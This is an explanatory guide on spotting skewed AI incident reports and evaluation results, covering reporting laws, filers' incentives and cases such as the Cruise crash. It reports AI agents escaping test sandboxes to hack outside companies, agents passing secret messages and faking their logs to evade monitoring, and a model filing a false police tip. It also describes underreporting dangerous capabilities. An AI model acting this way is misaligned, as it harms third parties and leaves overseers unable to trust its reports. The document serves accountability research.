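# Detecting Manipulated AI Incident Reports and Evaluation Results

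## Who files incident reports and evaluation results, and what they stand to gain

An AI incident report is an account, sent to an authority or a database, of an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Examples include a company's notice to a road-safety regulator that one of its driverless cars has hit somebody, and a newspaper story about a harmful chatbot, forwarded by a volunteer to a public database. An evaluation submission is a test result, or a model that someone hands over for testing, that other people will use to make a judgement, such as whether to buy the system or allow it on the market.

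Regulators, buyers and researchers rely on incident reports and evaluation results because they mostly cannot observe AI systems directly. Much of what they receive comes from interested parties, meaning anyone who stands to gain or lose from what a report or result contains. These include the system's developer, the company that uses it, a rival, a person suing over it, a campaign group and an evaluator paid to run the test. Having an interest does not make anyone dishonest, but it gives readers a reason to ask which way an account might be skewed.

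People do not agree on what counts as an AI incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the competing definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit, counts any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, counts only harm that has happened, and classifies events that could plausibly lead to harm as hazards instead. The two collections can therefore differ on whether a near miss is an incident, even when nobody is trying to mislead anyone.

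### Manipulation and its lookalikes

Strategic manipulation is the shaping of a report or result to change the reader's decision. Its defining feature is intent, which is seldom visible in the text but is on record in one case. On 2 October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a driverless-vehicle company in San Francisco, ran over a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The car stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it and dragged her more than 20 feet. The next day, Cruise sent a written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The report left out the dragging, although the form called for a description of what happened after the crash. Cruise employees gave NHTSA a video that showed the dragging that same day, but the company never corrected the written report. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise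 Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a press release of November 2024, records that the company accepted responsibility for the charge and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Incidents can also go unreported because nobody has noticed them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three occasions on which the company's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests that should have been cut off from the internet. The earliest was in April, but Anthropic found all three only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything either, so by Anthropic's account nobody could have reported the April incident in May.

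The same episode also provides an example of error. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which it had missed because its first search had not covered a set of transcripts. It also retracted part of its July explanation, saying it had been too strong to claim that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. Both mistakes had made the original account milder than the corrected one, so the direction of a mistake cannot by itself distinguish error from manipulation. Anthropic published the corrections itself, which suggests error, although the explanation of how the mistakes happened also comes from Anthropic.

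Developers can also lawfully leave some incidents unreported. SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most capable AI models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to draw out such behaviour and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a criminological study of that year's incidents with AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision), concludes that nearly all of them appear to fall outside the definition, though it leaves the question open for a proper legal analysis. If its reading is correct, the law did not require developers to report those incidents.

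Readers often can't tell from the document alone which of these they are looking at. NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla after identifying numerous crash reports submitted several months or more after the crashes. According to Claims Journal (2025), companies generally had to report a crash within one or five days of learning of it, and Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection problem that it said it had fixed. The dates on the reports would be the same whether the delays were caused by a data problem or by a wish to postpone bad news.

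### Where the reports go

Anyone can submit to the AI Incident Database, and editors review the submissions, most of which are press coverage. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents there in the first half of 2026, drawn from 5,866 submissions. 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of those submissions, and most of them had read an article and passed it on. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that two years earlier, four named people had supplied about half of the 657 incidents then on file. The database doesn't pay contributors, but it ranks them on a leaderboard to encourage more submissions. Because so few people supply most of the reports, the count may jump only because one volunteer had more time that month.

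The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also works from the news, but with software instead of volunteers. Language models sort clusters of stories into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* warns that the organisation does not verify the stories. Mengesha and colleagues report that the monitor holds 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. An interested party can influence either collection through a journalist, without filing anything.

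Companies send the reports that the law requires to authorities such as NHTSA or the state of California, and the public may never see them. Developers also publish system cards, which accompany new models and set out the developers' own test results and the faults they know of. Public leaderboards rank models by their scores on shared tests or by users' votes. In government testing before release, a developer gives a body such as the UK AI Security Institute access to a model, and the body's own staff run the tests. *Deviant Machines* singles out an incident report by that institute because it gave the number of runs as well as the number of failures, which company disclosures often lack.

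### Which way each party leans

Developers can gain from high scores on some tests and low scores on others. A high score in mathematics or coding helps sell a model, while a high score on a test of dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, can bring obligations and delays. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, noted in 2025 that Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed protections above the second of the company's levels. Such a promise gives a developer a reason to prefer a low score on tests of dangerous abilities.

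| Who files | Direction of the temptation | Usual means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer, on incidents | Fewer, milder, later | Leaving out a damaging detail; reading the definition narrowly; choosing the label and the date |
| Developer, on general ability | Higher scores | Publishing favourable results and withholding the rest (selective disclosure); tuning to the test; leaving test questions or close copies in the training data (contamination) |
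| Developer, on dangerous abilities | Lower scores | Testing a weaker version; making little effort to draw the ability out |
| Deployer (a company that puts an AI system to use) | Fewer and milder incidents, with the fault elsewhere | Blaming the user or the supplier; recording the event as an ordinary complaint |
| Rival | More and worse incidents for the competitor; lower scores for its models | Tips to journalists; slanted submissions; votes on leaderboards |
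| Litigant | Worse harm, and a plainer link to the AI system | An account written with the court in mind; publicity timed to the lawsuit |
| Campaigner | More and worse incidents | Picking dramatic cases; filing one event several times; urging supporters to file |
| Evaluator | Whatever pleases the party that pays or grants access | Mild wording; a narrow scope; tests left out |

These are only tendencies. A rival's complaint can be true, and a company may report something that embarrasses it. When Anthropic announced that Claude had broken into three companies, Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether the disclosure was a worry or marketing, since a model that can do such things is also a powerful product. An analyst's quip is weak evidence of motive, but an embarrassing report can still benefit the company that files it.

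The people who receive reports also have interests. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, point out that a regulator may avoid asking for reports if it expects them to reflect badly on its own work. Ordinary users mostly have no stake, but they also tend not to report. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which gathered accounts of AI misbehaviour from the social network X, gives several reasons, including that many people do not recognise odd behaviour as worth mentioning and that developers at companies may be unable to share transcripts. The incidents that do get reported therefore tend to be dramatic ones. All of this adds to under-reporting, the gap between the events that happened and those that somebody reported, and most of it involves no manipulation.

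### The party that knows most has most to lose

The company that built or ran the system usually knows the most about an incident, because it holds the logs and employs the engineers who can read them. *Deviant Machines* observes that the company also controls the record, the labels and the timing.

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies would become partners and share their own incident data. After eight years, most had not, which McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, attributes to legal risk. Cataloguing incidents documents harm, which a person must establish to sue for damages, and a company that is sued may have to give the other side its internal records in a process called discovery. The honest, detailed analysis of causes that would help engineers most would therefore also be the most useful to a plaintiff's lawyer.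 McGregor thinks the risk has grown since March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar suits awaiting the outcome. Many companies do collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve part of the same purpose without being labeled as records of harm.

This is one man's interpretation of other people's motives, and he runs a database that would benefit if companies changed their minds. But people who approach the question from other angles describe much the same thing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, reports evidence from cyber insurance that firms suppress investigation findings to avoid creating proof of negligence, and says there is no reason to expect AI to differ. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) finds that organisations are unsure what liability they take on when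 they document and share incidents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) gives trade secrets as another reason to withhold information.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to companies and read those companies' regular filings. For 950 of the incidents, the filings did not disclose that type of risk before or after the event. For 365 of the other 951, the relevant passages described harm only to the company itself, such as fines or lost revenue. A company may omit a risk because it thinks the risk is too small to matter, so the 950 cannot all be counted as manipulation. Still, an outsider would have learned little about these risks from the filings alone.

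Companies that fear their own records may also avoid keeping them, which makes manipulation harder to distinguish from ignorance. A company that deletes its logs after a few weeks will later have none to leave out of a report. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* attributes short retention to storage costs and privacy policies. Those are legitimate reasons, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has them or prefers not to know. McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements in a way that adds no liability. That might well make products safer, but it would do little to inform readers outside the company.

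### When honesty pays

Honest reporting can also have benefits. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching its own test records, and by the next day it had identified the three break-ins described above. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might not have found them. OpenAI has since given this kind of learning as a reason to publish more. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* quotes the company saying that such examples may help other developers spot the same problems. The newspaper also links the new openness to OpenAI's delayed share offering, which public trust would help.

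Candour can also lower liability if the authorities arrange for it. US aviation staff can report safety problems to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA removes the reporters' identities, and the regulator, with certain exceptions, cannot use the reports to punish anyone. Wei and Heim count more than two million reports since 1975. Cruise's candour came late, but the U.S. Attorney's Office still listed the company's internal investigation and its decision to publish the findings among the reasons for deferring prosecution.

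Reporting an incident may harm the reporter while mostly benefiting others. OpenAI was embarrassed in July, while much of the immediate benefit went to Anthropic and to companies that had not known of the intrusions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) predicts that reporting will work best where reporters share an interest in reducing the danger or where the law protects them. Copying the aviation scheme guarantees neither the shared interest nor the protection. When US railways set up a version of it, also under NASA, only 23 of some 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers, who compete hard and guard their technical details, would be much more willing to take part.

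Voluntary reports are also limited because the company chooses what to report. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* recounts that OpenAI admitted in September 2026 that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc, and that it had often saved up findings for a joint report or a system card. The company published six cases and a new procedure that lets any employee flag misbehaviour by a model and ask for its disclosure. Technical staff decide whether to disclose it, and OpenAI cautioned that the six cases do not show how often its models misbehave.

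## Reading a reporting rule for the distortions it invites

A company that reports voluntarily chooses what to disclose. A legal duty removes some of that choice, and how much depends on the rule's wording. Reading the rule before the reports helps, because a company with something to lose will often report only what the rule requires. Omitting the rest is lawful, and a reader who doesn't know where the duty ends can easily mistake a lawful omission for manipulation, or the reverse.

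The parts of a reporting rule to check are the definition of a reportable event (including how much harm it takes), who decides whether an event fits, what starts the reporting period, which facts the report must include, who can see or use it, whether the company has to correct it, and the penalties for a false statement. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a good place to start because New York and Illinois have copied its definition of a reportable event.

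### Which events count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
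- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm. The risk must be one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
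- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

If a thief copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would have nothing to report under the theft clause until somebody got hurt. The same is true if a model escapes its developer's control but does only financial damage. So nobody should take a lack of such reports in California as evidence that these events don't happen there. Only the deception clause covers events in which nobody is hurt, and whether it applies depends on what a test was for and how much a risk has grown. A company that would rather not file can describe the purpose of its tests broadly and the increase in risk as small, and it may sincerely believe both descriptions.

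Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which analyzes the bill as it stood in July 2025, describes a definition of an incident that covered any theft of weights, any loss of control that damaged property, and any deception of the developer outside a test for deception, whether or not the risk of catastrophe had grown. The committee's second analysis, from September and also titled *SB 53* (2025), reports that legislators had since responded to opponents' concerns by limiting some kinds of incident to those that cause harm, dropping a requirement for independent audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and exempting false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

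Interested parties took part in the drafting. According to the San Francisco Public Press, Anthropic gave technical assistance, and the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, held discussions with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. Neither fact shows who asked for which cut, and Anthropic supported the bill. But if a company gets an event removed from a definition, it can leave that event out of every later report without breaking the rule.

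New York made a similar change, but more abruptly. Counsel Stack's *§ 1420. Definitions* preserves the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. In that version, a "safety incident" could be a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, as long as the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. When Hochul signed the bill, she complained that it was too broad and vague. Amendments signed in March 2026 aligned the law with California's, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) now has the same four kinds of incident, as does the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

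The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027. Commentary may rely on an outdated version of a law, so the version used is worth checking. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's memo from July, still gives New York's catastrophe threshold as 100 people, although the March amendments had lowered it to 50.

### Who decides, and when the clock starts

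Under all three state laws, the developer makes the first decision about whether an event qualifies. If it decides the event doesn't, the state may never hear about it. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, can disagree only if it learns of the event some other way, such as from the press or a member of the public. Only the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty in court, and only from a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they face no fine under California's law if they don't.

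California allows 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident". That might mean the day an engineer notices something odd in the logs, or the day the company's lawyers conclude that it was a critical safety incident. So a company that wants more time has a reason to investigate slowly and delay any firm conclusion. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) makes this harder by starting its 72 hours either when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours but uses only the reasonable-belief trigger, so an outsider with access to the company's messages could work out when the period began. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

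Under federal securities law, a company's own conclusion alone triggers the duty to disclose a cybersecurity incident. Public companies must disclose an incident within four business days if they determine that it is material to investors, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA in September 2026. The four days do not start while a company is still deciding whether the incident is material.

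None of these reporting periods starts until someone looks for an incident. Anthropic found its April break-in only when it searched its test records in late July, so under any of these wordings the period would have started in July. A company that never searched its records would never have missed the deadline. Readers who see a short gap between discovery and report should also check how long before discovery the event happened.

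### What goes into the report, and what happens to it

SB 53 requires the state's reporting form to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The list omits the date of discovery, which is when the 15-day limit starts. Unless the Office of Emergency Services adds a question about it, a late report can look the same as one filed on time. The list also omits the version of the model, the number of test runs behind a failure, and whether the developer has told the victim, so a report could leave out all of these and still be complete.

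Asking for the reasons an incident qualifies also makes the developer argue, in writing and to a state agency, that its own product caused a critical safety incident. The form has no option for incidents that the developer doubts qualify but that the agency may want to know about. A cautious lawyer would probably advise against filing in doubtful cases.

In all three states, a developer that learns more after filing "may file" an amended report but doesn't have to. Companies do sometimes leave serious omissions in place, as Cruise did when its crash report left out the dragging of a pedestrian. A first report written early in an investigation tends to be vague, and where amendment is optional, the vague version can remain the official one. An old, unamended report is best read as a record of what the company was willing to say in its first few days.

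California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. The law sensibly exempts good-faith statements, since an engineer's honest early guess may turn out wrong, but the state must then consider what the company believed at the time and whether that belief was reasonable. Omissions are even harder to prosecute because California's text mentions only statements, so a prosecutor would need to show that what the company did write was misleading because of what it left out. Counsel Stack's *§ 1421. Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use* records that the first version of New York's law expressly banned knowing "omissions" in the documents it required.

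The maximum penalty for a false statement also varies by state. California caps it at $1 million per violation. Illinois allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York sets the same maximums as Illinois, but the law firm Davis Polk points out that New York's law provides no way to enforce its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. The state can penalise a large developer for misdescribing its compliance with its own safety framework and for failing to report an incident.

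All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. This gives companies one less reason to hold back, but it protects them much less than US aviation staff are protected. SB 53 lets the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services pass reports to other agencies, does not bar their use in court, and leaves existing legal remedies intact, so a company's lawyers will draft reports with a later lawsuit in mind. The public will see only an annual summary without names. California is due to produce the first of these from January 2027.

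### Europe, the roads and the White House

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Article 73 covers providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, who must report to national authorities. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This threshold is far below California's 50 people or $1 billion, though most of these categories still require harm to have occurred.

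Article 73 sets better reporting deadlines than the American state laws. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a critical-infrastructure failure. A slow investigation can't delay the report past these limits, and the provider may send an incomplete report first and a full one later.

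The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments to EU digital law, kept Article 73's application date of 2 August 2026 but postponed the main sections of Chapter III of the Act, including the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it formally applies already, but it places a duty only on providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply yet. In practice the effect is close to a delay, so an absence of Article 73 reports in December 2026 would not indicate how safe these systems are.

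The US order on crashes involving automated vehicles, which NHTSA first issued in 2021, relies much less on the company's opinion. A company must report a crash if the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash had one of several listed results, such as a death, a trip to hospital or an airbag going off. The 30-second window prevents a company from avoiding a report by having the system hand back control just before the collision and then saying that a human was driving. The reporting deadline runs from when the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not confirmed the facts. The order also covers test vehicles on public roads.

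In June 2025, NHTSA loosened the order, giving companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes. A crash involving a car with driver assistance, rather than full automation, no longer has to be reported just because the car was towed. Minor crashes of fully automated vehicles go into monthly reports, and those with less than $1,000 of damage no longer have to be reported. Fewer reports after that month may just reflect the new thresholds. The order's main weakness is the crash description. Cruise left the dragging out of it, and companies can ask NHTSA to withhold it from the public as confidential business information.

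In October 2026 the White House demanded that companies disclose AI incidents immediately. That is stricter than any deadline in the state laws, but the demand named no penalty. A company that disagrees about what to disclose, or when, risks political displeasure but no penalty that an outsider could look up. The resulting disclosures are evidence of what companies choose to disclose under pressure, and shouldn't be counted as if the law had required them.

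### One event under every rule

Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent's hacking skills in an environment the developer believes is sealed. The agent finds a way out and enters an outside company's systems. Nobody is hurt, and nothing of great value is lost.

| Rule | Must the developer report it? | By when | By whose judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only if the agent also deceived the developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery | The developer's; the Attorney General can sue |
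| New York, from January 2027 | Same test; no duty in December 2026 | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | The developer's; the Attorney General can sue |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Same test; no duty in December 2026 | 72 hours from reasonable belief | The developer's; the Attorney General can sue |
| EU, Article 55 | Possibly, depending on the damage and on whether the model was already on the market | Without undue delay; five days under the voluntary code for a serious cybersecurity breach | The provider's; the AI Office can challenge it |
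| EU, Article 73 | No, since a general hacking agent is not a high-risk system | – | – |
| US crash order | No, since there was no crash | – | – |
| White House demand | The government expects it, with no penalty for refusing | Immediately | In practice, the company's |

An intrusion that hurts nobody does not clearly meet the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, unless, for example, the agent breached data-protection law by reading personal data. But the Act's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, commits signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days. However, the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place "in real world conditions". Lawyers could disagree about whether a test that was meant to be sealed but wasn't counts as real-world testing, so a developer could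 stay silent in good faith.

Other US laws might happen to apply. CNA notes that every state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information, and that the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that misrepresent the safety of their products. But a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public if there is no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors.

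*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, describes how California applied SB 53 after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a state assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law. The law also did not cover the later cases at Anthropic and Meta. *Deviant Machines* had already reached a similar view, and Snow's testimony agrees with it on the most serious case, the Hugging Face hack.

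It's less obvious why the OpenAI case fell short. Mission Local describes the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation, but the statute excludes tests only in its deception clause, and only tests designed to elicit deception. OpenAI was testing hacking. According to the evaluation group METR, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks much like deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring. Presumably the case failed the remaining condition, that the behaviour demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Around 700 agents had joined an attack on an outside company. If that doesn't show such an increase, it is hard to say what would, short of an actual catastrophe. A developer facing a milder case could now cite this one as a reason not to file.

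OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, the broader 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, but after the hack they publicly called for a stronger SB 53. By then OpenAI had disclosed the incident, so a wider duty would have required little more of it in this case and would bind competitors that had kept quiet. That is a reason to discount the call as evidence of OpenAI's candour, but it has little bearing on whether the proposal is good. Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The threshold is so high that a company may send the state no reports whether it complies fully or ignores the law.

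### Why silence can survive

Reporting duties would matter less if the public assumed the worst of a company that says nothing. Economists have worked out when this happens. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied a seller who knows a product's quality and can either prove it or keep quiet, but can't lie.

Suppose product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If buyers assume that a silent seller's product is average, at 50, then every seller above 50 will disclose their quality to get a better price. The silent sellers now lie between 0 and 50, so buyers lower their assumption to 25. Sellers between 25 and 50 then disclose as well, and so on, until only the seller with the worst product has nothing to gain by disclosing. Sellers disclose without a law requiring it because buyers treat silence as a sign of low quality.

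Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this can fail when buyers are unsure whether the seller knows anything. Some silent sellers are hiding bad news and others have no news. Buyers can't tell them apart, so a seller with bad news can pass as uninformed by staying silent.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate with the same 0-to-100 scale. Let *p* be the chance that a seller has information. An informed seller discloses if its quality is above some cut-off *t*, and *t* must equal the average quality that buyers expect from silence, since a seller exactly at the cut-off should be indifferent. The silent group consists of uninformed sellers, who average 50, and informed sellers below the cut-off, who average *t*/2. Solving for the cut-off gives

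*t* = 100 × √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

If there is a 75% chance that a seller has information, the cut-off *t* is about 33, so a third of informed sellers stay silent. Half the silent sellers know nothing, and the average value of what they sell is 50. The other half are hiding something, and their average is about 17. Buyers correctly expect an average of 33 from silent sellers, but can't tell which half a given seller belongs to. If the chance rises to 96%, the cut-off falls to about 17. As *p* approaches certainty, the cut-off approaches zero, which gives Grossman's and Milgrom's result.

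AI incidents mostly resemble Dye's case, because outsiders rarely know whether a developer has had an incident or has looked for one. Before its July search, Anthropic was silent because it had nothing to report.

Disclosure also exposes a company to lawsuits and embarrassment, whereas the 1981 models assume that it costs nothing. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a cost of disclosure is enough to keep some bad news hidden, even when everyone knows the company has news. And outsiders can check only part of an AI developer's account. Mission Local reports that the outside researchers OpenAI allowed to study the Hugging Face attack could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected irregularities in May. It also reports that the researchers agreed not to investigate how well the company had responded.

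Sometimes the conditions are closer to Grossman's and Milgrom's. Once a victim has gone public, everyone knows there is something to explain, and a developer that refuses to comment will look bad. OpenAI's disclosure in July may have had a weaker effect of the same kind on its rivals. It showed that test agents could escape, so people could reasonably ask whether other companies had checked. Anthropic may well have begun its search for its own sake, but staying silent would also have looked a little worse than before.

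When incident reports are confidential, only the small state office that receives them can see which developers haven't filed and interpret the lack of reports. A buyer reading California's anonymous annual summary won't be able to distinguish a developer that reported three incidents from one that reported none. Confidentiality may still be worth having if it brings in more reports.

A rule can make it harder to hide incidents by not reporting them, without lowering its harm threshold. It could require each developer to declare every quarter which records it has searched and, if true, that it found no reportable incident. A developer that had found one would then have to make a false statement to appear to have none. SB 53 and the New York and Illinois texts do not require such a declaration for incidents. The closest requirement is that large developers send a summary of any assessment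 of catastrophic risk from internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the developer set that other schedule, while New York requires the regulator's agreement.

### How wide a duty should be

The obvious response to the events of summer 2026 is to widen the definition. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on carrying out SB 53 by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. It describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for later policy. The law missed the best-documented loss of control so far, so it is not serving that purpose very well.

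Broad reporting duties also cause problems, because someone has to sort the reports. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Companies have to sort incidents too. DWT advises developers to make sure their staff can tell a technical bug from a critical safety incident in time to meet New York's 72-hour deadline, which is already hard with a narrow definition.

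A reporting rule can also invite defensive filing, in which a company reports everything so that nobody can accuse it of hiding anything. Előd Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) analyses this in banks, which must report transactions that might involve money laundering. If the penalty for missing a case is high and a needless report costs little, banks report almost everything, and the authorities lose the benefit of the banks' judgement about which cases matter. An AI developer could overreport on purpose to bury one damaging incident among hundreds of trivial ones, giving readers the wrong impression even though every report is accurate.

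Banking is an imperfect comparison because banks handle enormous numbers of transactions, while only a few frontier developers exist. Even a fairly broad reporting duty might produce a manageable number of reports, at least if it excluded routine failures such as a chatbot's wrong answers. But nobody has published a count of these companies' near misses, so it's hard to be confident.

How easily an outsider can check whether a reporting duty has been triggered probably matters more than how wide the duty is. Whether an incident "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a matter of opinion, and a developer can honestly hold a convenient one, but logs can usually settle whether a model under the developer's control gained unauthorised access to somebody else's computer. A rule built on such facts could cover the test escapes without covering every bug. The crash order already works roughly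 this way, requiring quick reports for listed serious outcomes and monthly ones for lesser crashes. An AI version would miss new kinds of incident that weren't on its list, so it would still need a general clause, which would again depend on the developer's judgement.

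## Checking a single incident report

A reader who knows what the rule required can check the report itself in five steps:

1. Fix the timeline. Note when the event happened, when the filer discovered it, when it reported it and when it made any correction, and who supplied each date.
2. List the facts that the form required, and mark each one as present, missing or withheld.
3. Compare the narrative with records that the filer does not control, such as bystanders' video, emergency-service logs, the injured person's account, or the server logs of an organisation that the AI system contacted.
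4. Compare successive versions of the report with each other, and with what the filer told other authorities and the press.
5. Ask which of the omissions favour the filer.

Assessing motive comes last because almost every incident report leaves something out, and a reader who starts out suspicious will think every omission is deliberate.

### Measuring delay from the right date

A false tip to Philadelphia police shows why the timeline needs a separate discovery date. Late on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders, saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic had set the model to do example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The tip went to spam and no homicide investigator saw it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic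 discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

The police complained of a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident", which combines two separate delays. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip, which is evidence about how well it monitors its models, and another 9 days to report it. Only those 9 days are evidence about its willingness to report. If Anthropic had found the tip the next morning and waited 80 days to report it, the total would still have been 81 days, but the case would look far worse.

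The 9 days are also harder to check. The police have their own evidence of when the tip arrived and when Anthropic contacted them, but the date of discovery comes from Anthropic alone, and a company that wanted to look prompt would have a reason to misreport it. Anthropic told the police that it had shut down the automated test after finding the tip. The shutdown should have left a dated record in its systems, which an investigator could ask for.

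The company may refuse to release its logs. Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained in September that Anthropic had not released the logs he had requested about its earlier cybersecurity incidents. Logs can contain other people's data and details useful to attackers, so a refusal is weak evidence of concealment, but it leaves outsiders relying on the company's word.

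Some of what Anthropic published suggests that its account is honest. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the company disclosed that its instructions had told the model never to log in, create accounts or make purchases, but had not ruled out submitting forms. That makes Anthropic look careless, and a company trying to protect its image would have been tempted to leave it out. However, the Polish news outlet RMF24 noted that the public report did not give details of all the government agencies involved. The incidents that Anthropic reported to the authorities also included fictitious visa applications on the State Department's website. The agencies may have asked for discretion, so a reader would want to ask them before drawing a conclusion from the missing details.

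### The Cruise crash, hour by hour

Few incidents have left as detailed a record as the Cruise crash of October 2023. Much of it comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors.

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a Nissan knocked the pedestrian into the path of the Cruise car, which then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's contractors began arriving within 15 minutes, and one of them saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had finally stopped. Early news stories blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan, and Cruise's managers concentrated on correcting them. Shortly after midnight, press staff who did not yet know about the dragging drafted a line for reporters saying the car had come to a complete stop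 immediately after the impact.

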